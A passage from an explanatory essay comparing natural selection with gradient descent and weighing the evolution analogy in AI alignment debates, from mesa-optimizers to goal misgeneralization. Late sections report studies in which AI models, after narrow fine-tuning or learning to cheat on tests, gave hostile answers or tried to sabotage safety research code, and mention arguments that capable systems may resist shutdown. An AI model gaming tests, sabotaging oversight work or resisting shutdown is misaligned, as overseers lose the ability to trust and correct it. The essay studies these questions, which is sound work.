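Yet they trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits using only 20 mutants per step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. They suggest that this worked because SGD's steps vary widely in direction. For batches of four images, the most common angle between two possible SGD steps was 80 degrees, so many different directions count as acceptable steps. The mutants that improved the network also differed in direction about as much as random directions do. The experiment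 shows that selection among a few mutants can train such a network, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, and the network's path need not resemble SGD's.

Another test supports the link to Gillespie and Orr. About half of all random changes to a newly initialized network improved the loss, but after training nearly all made it worse. When the researchers added new kinds of digit to the task, a small share of changes became beneficial again, as the model predicts for a population whose environment has just changed.

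In all this work, the loss function changes from batch to batch while the mutants compete, but its average stays fixed because the batches come from one dataset.

### Variation as a learning rate

Other derivations follow the average of a whole population. Let $z$ be a trait, $w$ an organism's fitness and $V$ the variance of the trait. If mutation does not shift the average, Price's equation gives its change over one generation as

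$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(z, \frac{w}{\bar w}\right) = V\,b,$$

where $b$ is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of relative fitness against the trait. For a narrow population, $b$ is the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as the learning rate, as it did for the trait with a moving optimum. With several traits, $V$ is a matrix, and selection acts more strongly in directions with more variation. Russell Lande published an equation of this form in the 1970s, which Grimmer describes as "literally gradient ascent".

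Price's equation is an identity, so it holds no matter what determines fitness. It correctly describes the change in one generation even if the slope reverses in the next.

Otwinowski and LaMont, who compared selection with optimization using the exact solution for constant fitness, connect this equation to the natural gradient, which is steepest ascent under the Shahshahani metric. According to Grimmer, they also noticed a resemblance to Newton's method when selection is strong. Newton's method uses curvature to jump straight to the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. To see the resemblance, suppose log fitness is $-\tfrac12cz^2$ and the trait follows a bell curve. Without mutation, one generation of selection gives

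$$\bar z \to \frac{\bar z}{1+cV}, \qquad V \to \frac{V}{1+cV}.$$

If $cV$ is 100, the average covers 99% of the distance to the peak in one generation. But the variance also falls by 99%, which leaves little variation for selection to act on if the peak later moves. Grimmer reports that Otwinowski and LaMont had to add new forms of recombination to stop the variation from collapsing.

A result called conjugate natural selection extends the idea to populations that one describes with a few parameters, $\theta$, such as the average and variance of a bell curve. Selection may push the real population out of that family of shapes, so one looks for the closest motion within it. Choose $d\theta/dt$ to minimize

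$$\sum_i x_i\left[\frac{d\log x_i}{dt} - (f_i-\bar f)\right]^2,$$

the average squared error in the types' growth rates. The solution is natural gradient ascent on mean fitness, calculated with each $f_i$ held at its present value. This works for any fitnesses, including those that depend on the mix of types. However, it describes only the part of the change in mean fitness that remains when the $f_i$ do not move, as Fisher's theorem does on Price's reading.

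Steven Frank's force-metric-bias law of 2025 is the most general of these results. Grimmer gives it as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

Here $f$ is a force, such as a gradient, and the metric $M$ determines how strongly the parameters respond to it, as variance does under selection. The bias $b$ covers other systematic changes, and $\xi$ is noise. Natural selection, SGD, Newton's method and Bayesian updating all fit this form with different choices of the four terms. Grimmer objects that the law classifies algorithms without explaining which biological mechanism would produce them, and that its noise term is assumed rather than derived. Because so many processes fit this form, fitting it does not guarantee that any particular function keeps rising.

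### Lineages and the noise relation

Grimmer tries to derive the noise as well. He considers a population that reproduces asexually and is large enough to evolve without randomness. Fitness, $F(x)$, depends on the genome and the environment but not on which other organisms are present. Mutation adds a random change with variance $\mu^2$ in every direction.

Suppose part of this population forms a narrow bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. Selection multiplies the curve by $F$. If log fitness has slope $k$, this moves the curve's centre by $\sigma^2k$ and leaves its width unchanged. Mutation then increases the variance to $\sigma^2+\mu^2$. A lineage founded by one individual therefore moves slowly at first and then speeds up. With $\mu^2 = 0.0001$ and $k = 1$, it moves about 0.5 in 100 generations, covering nearly three quarters of that distance in the last 50.

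Eventually the curve becomes too wide for the approximation, so Grimmer follows only part of it. A bell curve with variance 5 is a mixture of narrower curves, each with variance 3, whose centres are scattered with variance 2. Anyone who picks one of the narrower curves at random and follows it adds a random shift with variance 2. In general, the variance of the shift, $w_g^2$, in generation $g$ must satisfy

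$$w_g^2 = \mu^2 - (\sigma_{g+1}^2 - \sigma_g^2).$$

He calls this the noise relation. The variance is also the learning rate, so a constant learning rate requires noise of exactly $\mu^2$. Lowering the rate adds noise, so under the common schedule $\sigma_t^2 = c/t$ the noise is $\mu^2 + c/(t^2+t)$. Raising the rate reduces the noise, but the noise $w_g^2$ cannot be negative, so the rate can rise by at most $\mu^2$ per generation.

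Since no organism's fitness depends on the others, each part of the population evolves as if it were alone. Following every lineage separately and weighting each by its accumulated growth therefore recovers the whole population exactly. This works for any way of dividing the population, so Grimmer can choose lineages whose variance matches the step sizes of a particular algorithm. SGD, damped versions of Newton's method and several approximations of natural gradient descent all describe possible lineages, given suitable noise.

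This freedom also limits what we can conclude about evolution from the result. At one extreme, one can follow single individuals, with no variance. Every lineage is then a random walk unaffected by the gradient, and selection appears only in the weights. At the other extreme, one can treat the whole population as a single lineage with no noise. Grimmer illustrates the contrast with a maze of flat corridors and lethal walls. A lineage of single individuals escapes only by drifting, but the whole population spreads along the corridors and escapes without randomness.

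All these descriptions are correct for the same population, so whether "evolution" follows SGD or a random walk depends partly on which organisms one groups together. Grimmer answers that the lineages are real groups of organisms and that a lineage's rapid climb is a real part of the population's history. The noise he describes also differs from ordinary genetic drift, which gets weaker as the population grows.

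### Changing Adam's momentum

Adam does not fit this scheme. It moves along a running average $m$ of recent gradients, so it can keep moving across regions where the gradient is zero. A lineage cannot do this, because without a fitness gradient it changes only by chance.

Grimmer multiplies the part of each step that comes from past gradients by

$$d = \frac{m\cdot Dq}{m\cdot Dm},$$

where $q$ is the current gradient of log fitness and the matrix $D$ holds a separate step size for each parameter. If $q$ equals $m$, then $d$ is 1 and the term is the same as Adam's. If there is no slope, or $m\cdot Dq$ is zero, the term vanishes. If the current gradient opposes the past ones, $d$ is negative and the term changes sign. Past gradients therefore no longer push the lineage. They only give it more variance in the direction that selection recently favoured. With the settings in his test, and apart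 from differences in $D$, the lineage responds 100 times as strongly to a slope along $m$ as to one across it.

Grimmer makes two further changes. First, he calculates Adam's step sizes from earlier gradients only, without the current one, because one has to choose the shape of a sub-population before knowing where its centre will be. Second, he adds noise according to a multidimensional version of the noise relation.

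Grimmer tested the result on a standard problem, a narrow, curved ridge leading to a peak. Noisy gradient ascent with equal variance in every direction mostly wandered, because the steep sides of the ridge limited its learning rate to 0.000003 while mutation had a variance of 0.0001. Both Adam and the modified version solved the problem. In the modified version, $d$ averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 28, so the contribution from past gradients often differed greatly from Adam's, although Grimmer calls the changes minor.

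### Uphill at every moment

A process can follow a gradient at every moment even if no function steadily rises or falls over time. This can happen when fitness changes, because successive steps may climb different functions. If fitness is fixed, every uphill step raises the same function.

Suppose organisms have two traits, and the population's current values are $x$ and $y$. A mutant with traits $X$ and $Y$ has fitness $yX - xY$ relative to a baseline, so its success depends on the population around it. The gradient with respect to the mutant's traits is $(y,-x)$. If the population follows it,

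$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x.$$

At $(1,0)$ fitness is $-Y$, so selection lowers the second trait. A quarter of a lap later, at $(0,-1)$, fitness is $-X$, so selection lowers the first. The population always moves in the direction that increases fitness fastest, and this takes it around the circle back to $(1,0)$. As in the $xy$ game, no function of its state can decrease throughout the lap, because the state returns to where it started. The population's own fitness, $yx - xy$, stays at zero throughout.

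Sourbut's argument applies to every step of this circle, because a mutant slightly uphill of its parent always has an advantage over a clone of that parent. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. The population circles even though, at each moment, the replicator equation moves it in the direction that increases mean payoff most steeply under the Shahshahani metric, with payoffs held at their current values.

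Sourbut thinks that selection weakly optimizes for fitness, because each step favours variants that are more likely to succeed in their circumstances. But he accepts that those circumstances keep changing, partly because of selection, and that successive gains need not add up to an advantage over distant ancestors. This happened with the yeast that lost to its own ancestor.

The derivations differ in how far they let fitness change.

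| Derivation | Can fitness change? | What successive steps climb |
|---|---|---|
| Sourbut | Not in the proof, though the argument for one step would survive changes between steps | The fixed fitness function, on average |
| Kucharavy and colleagues | From batch to batch, around a fixed average | The negative of the average loss, with batch noise |
| Otwinowski and LaMont | Not in their exact solution | Mean fitness |
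| Conjugate natural selection | Yes, in any way | Possibly a different function at each moment |
| Frank | Apparently, since Price's equation holds for any fitness | Possibly a different function in each generation |
| Grimmer | Between generations, but not with the mix of types | Average log fitness, if environments come from a fixed distribution |

Grimmer's version comes closest to SGD in the strict sense. If each generation meets an environment drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the environments act as batches, and their noise can have the correlations that Sourbut's critic asked for. On average, the lineage then climbs average log fitness, which can differ from average fitness. For example, if good and bad years are equally common, a type that doubles in good years and shrinks to 40% of its size in bad years has an average fitness of 1.2, but it loses 20% of its numbers over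 one good year and one bad year.

If the distribution of environments shifts, the lineage again climbs a changing function. If fitness depends on the mix of types, Grimmer's method of following lineages separately no longer works, because each lineage's growth depends on the others. When fitness depends on the other organisms present, none of these derivations gives a function that always decreases.

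## Human evolution as a precedent for AI training

Whether fitness behaves like a fixed loss matters to a dispute about AI safety, because some writers treat human evolution as a precedent for training AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which measures an organism's success in passing on its genes and counts its effect on relatives' reproduction.
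2. Humans pursue other things, such as sex, good food and status, and use contraception to avoid having children.
3. Training an AI by gradient descent is a similar process.
4. A trained AI may therefore pursue something other than its training objective.

Some versions replace the "may" with "will", and add that the AI's goals will be very far from the intended ones.

### Three versions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gave the argument its usual vocabulary. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, searches for a model that does well on a base objective, such as the loss. That model may itself search for options that score well on some objective. If so, the model is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective produced good results in training,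 so it may agree with the base objective there and differ elsewhere, which is called pseudo-alignment. In the paper's example, evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and people who decide not to have children show that the two objectives differ.

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger et al. reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search using an objective explicitly represented within them. No population contains such a representation of fitness, so evolution does not obviously meet their definition. But in a footnote they say they do not expect the comparison with evolution to withstand intense scrutiny, and call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

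In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become highly skilled in fields far from its training, but that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers want, will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and uses human evolution to support the forecast. Apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, since they could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

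Soares uses attractors to explain the difference. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". The goal those capabilities serve is a free parameter, and no comparable well pulls it towards the developers' goals. This resembles the line of minima $a+b=1$, where gradient flow corrects the sum of the two parameters but never their difference. However, a free parameter would also stay where training had left it, so to conclude that alignment will break, Soares needs the further claim that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to resist shutdown and other restrictions.

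Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, *A lot of people want kids* answers the objection that humans do want children by arguing that people care about proxies for fitness, such as love and family. People compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would want it if it proved safe, and conclude that parents value the child and not the genes. An AI that cared about kindness in this way might eventually find substitutes for it that no human would want.

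### The case that the argument needs a fixed target

The first premise specifies a target, the second compares humans with that target, and the third assumes that training has the same kind of target.

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), rejects the first premise. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. The pale allele starts at a frequency of 60%, and he lets all the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one copy, and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, every pale allele leaves 45 copies on average and every dark allele 32.5. These averages are the alleles' fitnesses, and they only measure how strongly the breeder is selecting for pale wings. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches a similar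 conclusion about four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were better camouflaged in England until soot darkened its cities. Dark moths were then better camouflaged until the air became cleaner, when the advantage returned to pale ones. Sotala adds a textbook case in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. These trees spread until only trees are left. They then shade one another and have less energy for fruit, so mean fitness is lower than before.

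The Lyapunov contrast between gradient descent and natural selection strengthens this objection. Outside special cases, mean fitness can fall under natural selection, and there may be no function of the population's state that always rises. Anyone who says that humans are "misaligned with evolution" must then choose a measure of alignment, and the answer depends on which measure they choose.

| Yardstick | Verdict on humans |
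|---|---|
| Number of people alive | Success, at about eight billion |
| Children per person, compared with the number possible | Failure |
| Average change in genes' shares of the human gene pool | Neither, because the shares always add up to one |
| Share of all living things | Depends on how one weights different organisms |

As for the third row, the replicator equation contains only differences in fitness, so selection among humans responds to differences in how many children people have, not to a general fall in birth rates. On the last row, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (tailcalled, 2024) points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

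Even the meaning of "gene" is disputed. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that selection favours inherited traits, regardless of what carries them. If selection favoured copies of a molecule, organisms could easily succeed by filling their cells with spare DNA, but they generally do not. Children without DNA might therefore count as a success if they resembled their parents and could pass on that resemblance.

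A fixed loss leaves much less room for such disputes. Anyone with the data and the weights can compute it, and under gradient flow it always falls. Sotala infers that an AI trained on one constant criterion should keep to it more reliably than humans keep to fitness. That doesn't follow from the contrast alone. A constant criterion determines what training rewards, but the trained model might still earn the reward for some other reason.

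### The case that a local push is enough

One commenter on Sotala's post accepted most of its biology and rejected its conclusion. Human drives spread because people who had them left more descendants in the conditions of the time. Those conditions have changed, and the same drives now affect reproduction differently. For this to happen, selection only has to push towards reproduction locally, as it does in Sourbut's derivation, and successive pushes need not climb the same function. On this view, the modern world corresponds to deployment, when people use a trained model on inputs unlike its training data.

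The commenter also denied that the favoured traits are arbitrary. A breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce, whereas in nature the favoured colour is whichever survives in the existing surroundings. So the successive targets have reproduction in common.

Another commenter put the same idea as a single rule. Animals that move from a cold climate to a warm one are selected first for long fur and then for short fur, but they are selected for "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" the whole time. A rule that covered every environment would amount to fitness. Selection keeps pushing fitness up, but fitness can still fall when the environment changes, as it did for the trait with a moving optimum. Sotala's critics can therefore correctly say that the criterion stayed the same, and he can correctly say that nothing kept rising. The commenter added that no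 animal carries the whole rule, because a species that lives in the cold for long enough loses its adaptations to heat. Similarly, a network trained on one task and then on another tends to get worse at the first.

The first commenter compared evolution with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing itself. Early in training it might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents, then drop it when they learn to defend. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour bacteria that do not. The comparison is fair to the extent that self-play, like training against a reward model that developers keep revising, has no fixed loss. But the payoffs in evolution change, while the rules of Go fix them, so in principle one can measure how far any version of AlphaGo is from perfect play.

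The third premise also needs some evidence that the two processes are alike. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists parallels, such as arms races between attackers and defenders, but none shows that the two processes instil goals in the same way. One speaker in *The Standard Analogy* grants that the processes differ but considers the differences irrelevant, because the main lesson is that human motives contain no representation of fitness.

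The exchange led Sotala to distinguish a weak claim, which he accepts, from a strong one, which he rejects. The weak claim is that a behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it useful, so training an AI to pursue a goal in one context gives no particular reason to expect it to pursue that goal in a very different one. The strong claim is that evolution shows AI will by default depart from its intended goal to a catastrophic degree. The commenter thought the argument had only ever needed the weak claim.

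The strong claim treats the distance between human goals and fitness as a forecast for AI. It needs a fixed target because the size of that distance depends on what it is measured against. The weaker claim, that a drive can outlast its purpose, requires only evidence of the drive and of the change in conditions.

The commenter tried to explain how large departures could arise without a fixed target by contrasting reflexes with abstract drives. A reflex such as blinking specifies the behaviour, while a drive such as curiosity or the fear of death leaves the behaviour to reasoning, so it can suddenly produce something new when circumstances change. People eradicated smallpox, for example, without evolving a drive to eradicate diseases. Sotala answered that people of any period would have understood the motive. The example shows that behaviour can change drastically while drives stay the same,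 but not how often such a change would be harmful.

### Why a falling loss does not settle the matter

Even if training reduces a fixed loss almost to zero, several different goals could have produced the model's good performance on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. In training, every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In later test mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two goals lead to different places.

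A small model shows why a Lyapunov function cannot choose between them. Suppose the agent's attraction to an object is $a$ if it is a door, plus $b$ if it is red, and training should bring the attraction of red doors to 1. The loss is

$$L(a,b) = (a+b-1)^2,$$

which is the loss with a line of minima again. Gradient flow leaves $a-b$ unchanged. If training starts from $(0.6, 0)$, it ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the agent prefers a blue door to a red object that is not a door. If it starts from $(0, 0.6)$, it ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$, and the agent prefers the red object. The loss falls to zero in both runs. If the training data also include red objects that should have no attraction, the loss becomes $(a+b-1)^2+b^2$. Its only minimum is $(1,0)$, so every starting point leads to an agent that cares only about doors.

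A change of environment after training also differs from the perturbations in Flint's definition. If the weights are perturbed during training, gradient descent moves them back towards low loss. Once developers stop updating the weights, nothing moves them back, whether the loss is measured on old data or new.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level, often without collecting the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

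A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Agents often run into the coin on their way. The researchers suggest that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

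More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that misgeneralization became rarer as more training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. As in the small model, the added examples distinguish two goals that the original data could not. But engineers can add such examples only if they have thought of the distinction. The experiments also do not show that the agent had a mesa-objective, because a habit of moving right would produce the same behavior.

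Language models provide more recent evidence. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, which the original model did not do. The same code had no such effect when the requests in the training data said it was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Later that year, Anthropic reported a related result from reinforcement learning on its own programming tasks. A model that learned to cheat on the tests also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

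In both cases, training rewarded nearly the same behaviour with and without the explanation, but the model learned different things from it. Neither result shows how often this happens in ordinary training, because Betley's group chose unusually narrow data and Anthropic had given its model information about ways to cheat.

### Learning that each generation loses

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humanity's sudden rise had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learns disappears when it dies, and only the slow change in genes carries over. This changed for humans when culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned.

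Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into a single long run and keep the weights, rather than deleting the results of billions of learning steps before each change to the design. Pope therefore thinks AI could not make a comparable gain by preserving learning that was previously wasted. He accepts that AI could still advance rapidly by contributing to AI research or gathering its own training data, but expects these routes to be less abrupt and easier to test.

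The Lyapunov contrast does not affect this objection, because animals would lose what they had learned when they died even if fitness never changed, and a training run without a fixed loss still keeps its weights. The objection mainly challenges Soares's forecast of a sudden jump, and does not affect the weaker claim that a trained system may have learned the wrong goal.

Pope has a separate objection to that claim. Each brain learns afresh from the world around it, so ancestral and modern humans are products of two training runs on different data. Modern people did not learn in the ancestral environment and then move to a city. In terms of Flint's square-root program, a modern upbringing is more like changing the 2 in the code to a 3 than like using the finished answer in a new setting.

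The contrast strengthens this objection if the system is a single brain, because a new environment changes the function that learning increases. But people also inherit the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and selection shaped those circuits in earlier environments. If the system is the genome, its use in a modern city resembles deployment. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that evolution works on the genome but draws the opposite lesson. Genes have to specify in advance a brain that will come to want something abstract, whatever its upbringing, while gradient descent adjusts the finished network directly. Evolution's failure at the harder task is therefore only weak evidence that gradient descent will fail.

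### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Sotala also disputes the second premise. He argues that the desire for sex was never the only desire that led people to have children. People also want to have children and to protect them, and they have always weighed these desires against others. Long before modern contraception, parents limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Modern people may be responding to their circumstances as foragers did. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

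His critic agreed that the drives are old but replied that they now produce fewer children, and guessed that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves. Sotala considers the fall in birth rates too recent to be strong evidence. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether to judge humans by their motives or by the results.

The Lyapunov contrast does not address this objection, because a mixture of drives might be the best solution even if fitness were perfectly fixed. A commenter gives the example of a dragonfly, whose brain is too small to represent the idea of fitness. A larger brain would use more energy than it was worth, so the dragonfly is fitter with simple drives. Humans could in principle calculate their fitness, but for most of their history they would probably have made too many mistakes. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay, imagines people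 who care only about fitness. They would refuse sweets that harmed their chances of reproducing, and grandmothers who became a net burden would kill themselves.

### Whether evolution aligned humans well

In the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, Jacob Cannell calls humanity an excellent example of successful alignment. He judges this by the fitness of the species as a whole, and by that measure humans have done extremely well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today if it had distracted humans from building an industrial civilization.

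One commenter calls Cannell's argument circular, because if AI destroys humanity, human drives will have served the species badly. A reply to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is that we can't test what a stronger urge to reproduce would have done, but we can count births. People have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, though they had the power to.

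The claim that evolution succeeded relies on the size of the human population. The Lyapunov contrast weakens this claim because selection does not reliably increase population size, as the examples of the nesting birds and Lenski's bacteria showed. A large human population is therefore not evidence that evolution instilled the goal it was selecting for. For the same reason, the contrast also counts against treating falling birth rates as proof of failure.

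Cannell limits his optimism to a world with many AI systems. He said he would not expect success with a single superintelligence that cared about human welfare as much as a random person cares about having descendants. With many systems, he thinks their selfish goals would cancel out and their shared concern for humans would add up. Suppose 100 systems each give a weight of 0.1 to human welfare and 0.9 to a different private goal. Human welfare then has a total weight of 10, and each private goal only 0.9. But if all 100 are copies of one model with the same private goal, that goal has a total weight of 90. Cannell's conclusion therefore depends on how independent the systems' errors are, which we cannot learn from the human case.

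### Breeders, genomes and concepts

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, proposes dogs as a better precedent than humans. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and control their surroundings, much as developers choose the training data and the rewards. The results of breeding are fairly encouraging, since most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves. Developers can also reward behaviour that no natural environment would have favoured.

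The Lyapunov contrast strengthens this objection, because a breeder with a constant aim supplies the fixed criterion that natural selection usually lacks, as a fixed loss does in training. But the contrast does not show that the animals acquire the breeder's goal. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with better owners. It answers that people would breed for intelligence and good values together, and check the results along the way. That would help as long as the checks could tell good values from behaviour that only looks good to the breeder.

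*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that another difference is that natural selection could not have pointed human motives directly at its own criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. Current AI systems, according to the essay, understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Soares had anticipated this kind of evidence in 2022, and argued that a model's ability to answer moral questions is little evidence of what it will pursue.

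In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between natural selection and gradient descent make AI more worrying. Natural selection had to build a brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA, too little to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. A simple way to make people seem trustworthy was therefore to make some of them actually care about honesty. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, so it can store a vast number of patterns of conversation, which makes such a shortcut less necessary. They conclude that gradient descent would probably not produce human values even in a perfect copy of the ancestral environment.

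The Lyapunov contrast does not affect either of these arguments, because both concern which of many low-loss models gradient descent is likely to find, and the loss falls whichever one it finds. To decide between the two arguments, researchers would have to test whether the concepts a model understands also govern its behaviour in situations its training did not cover.
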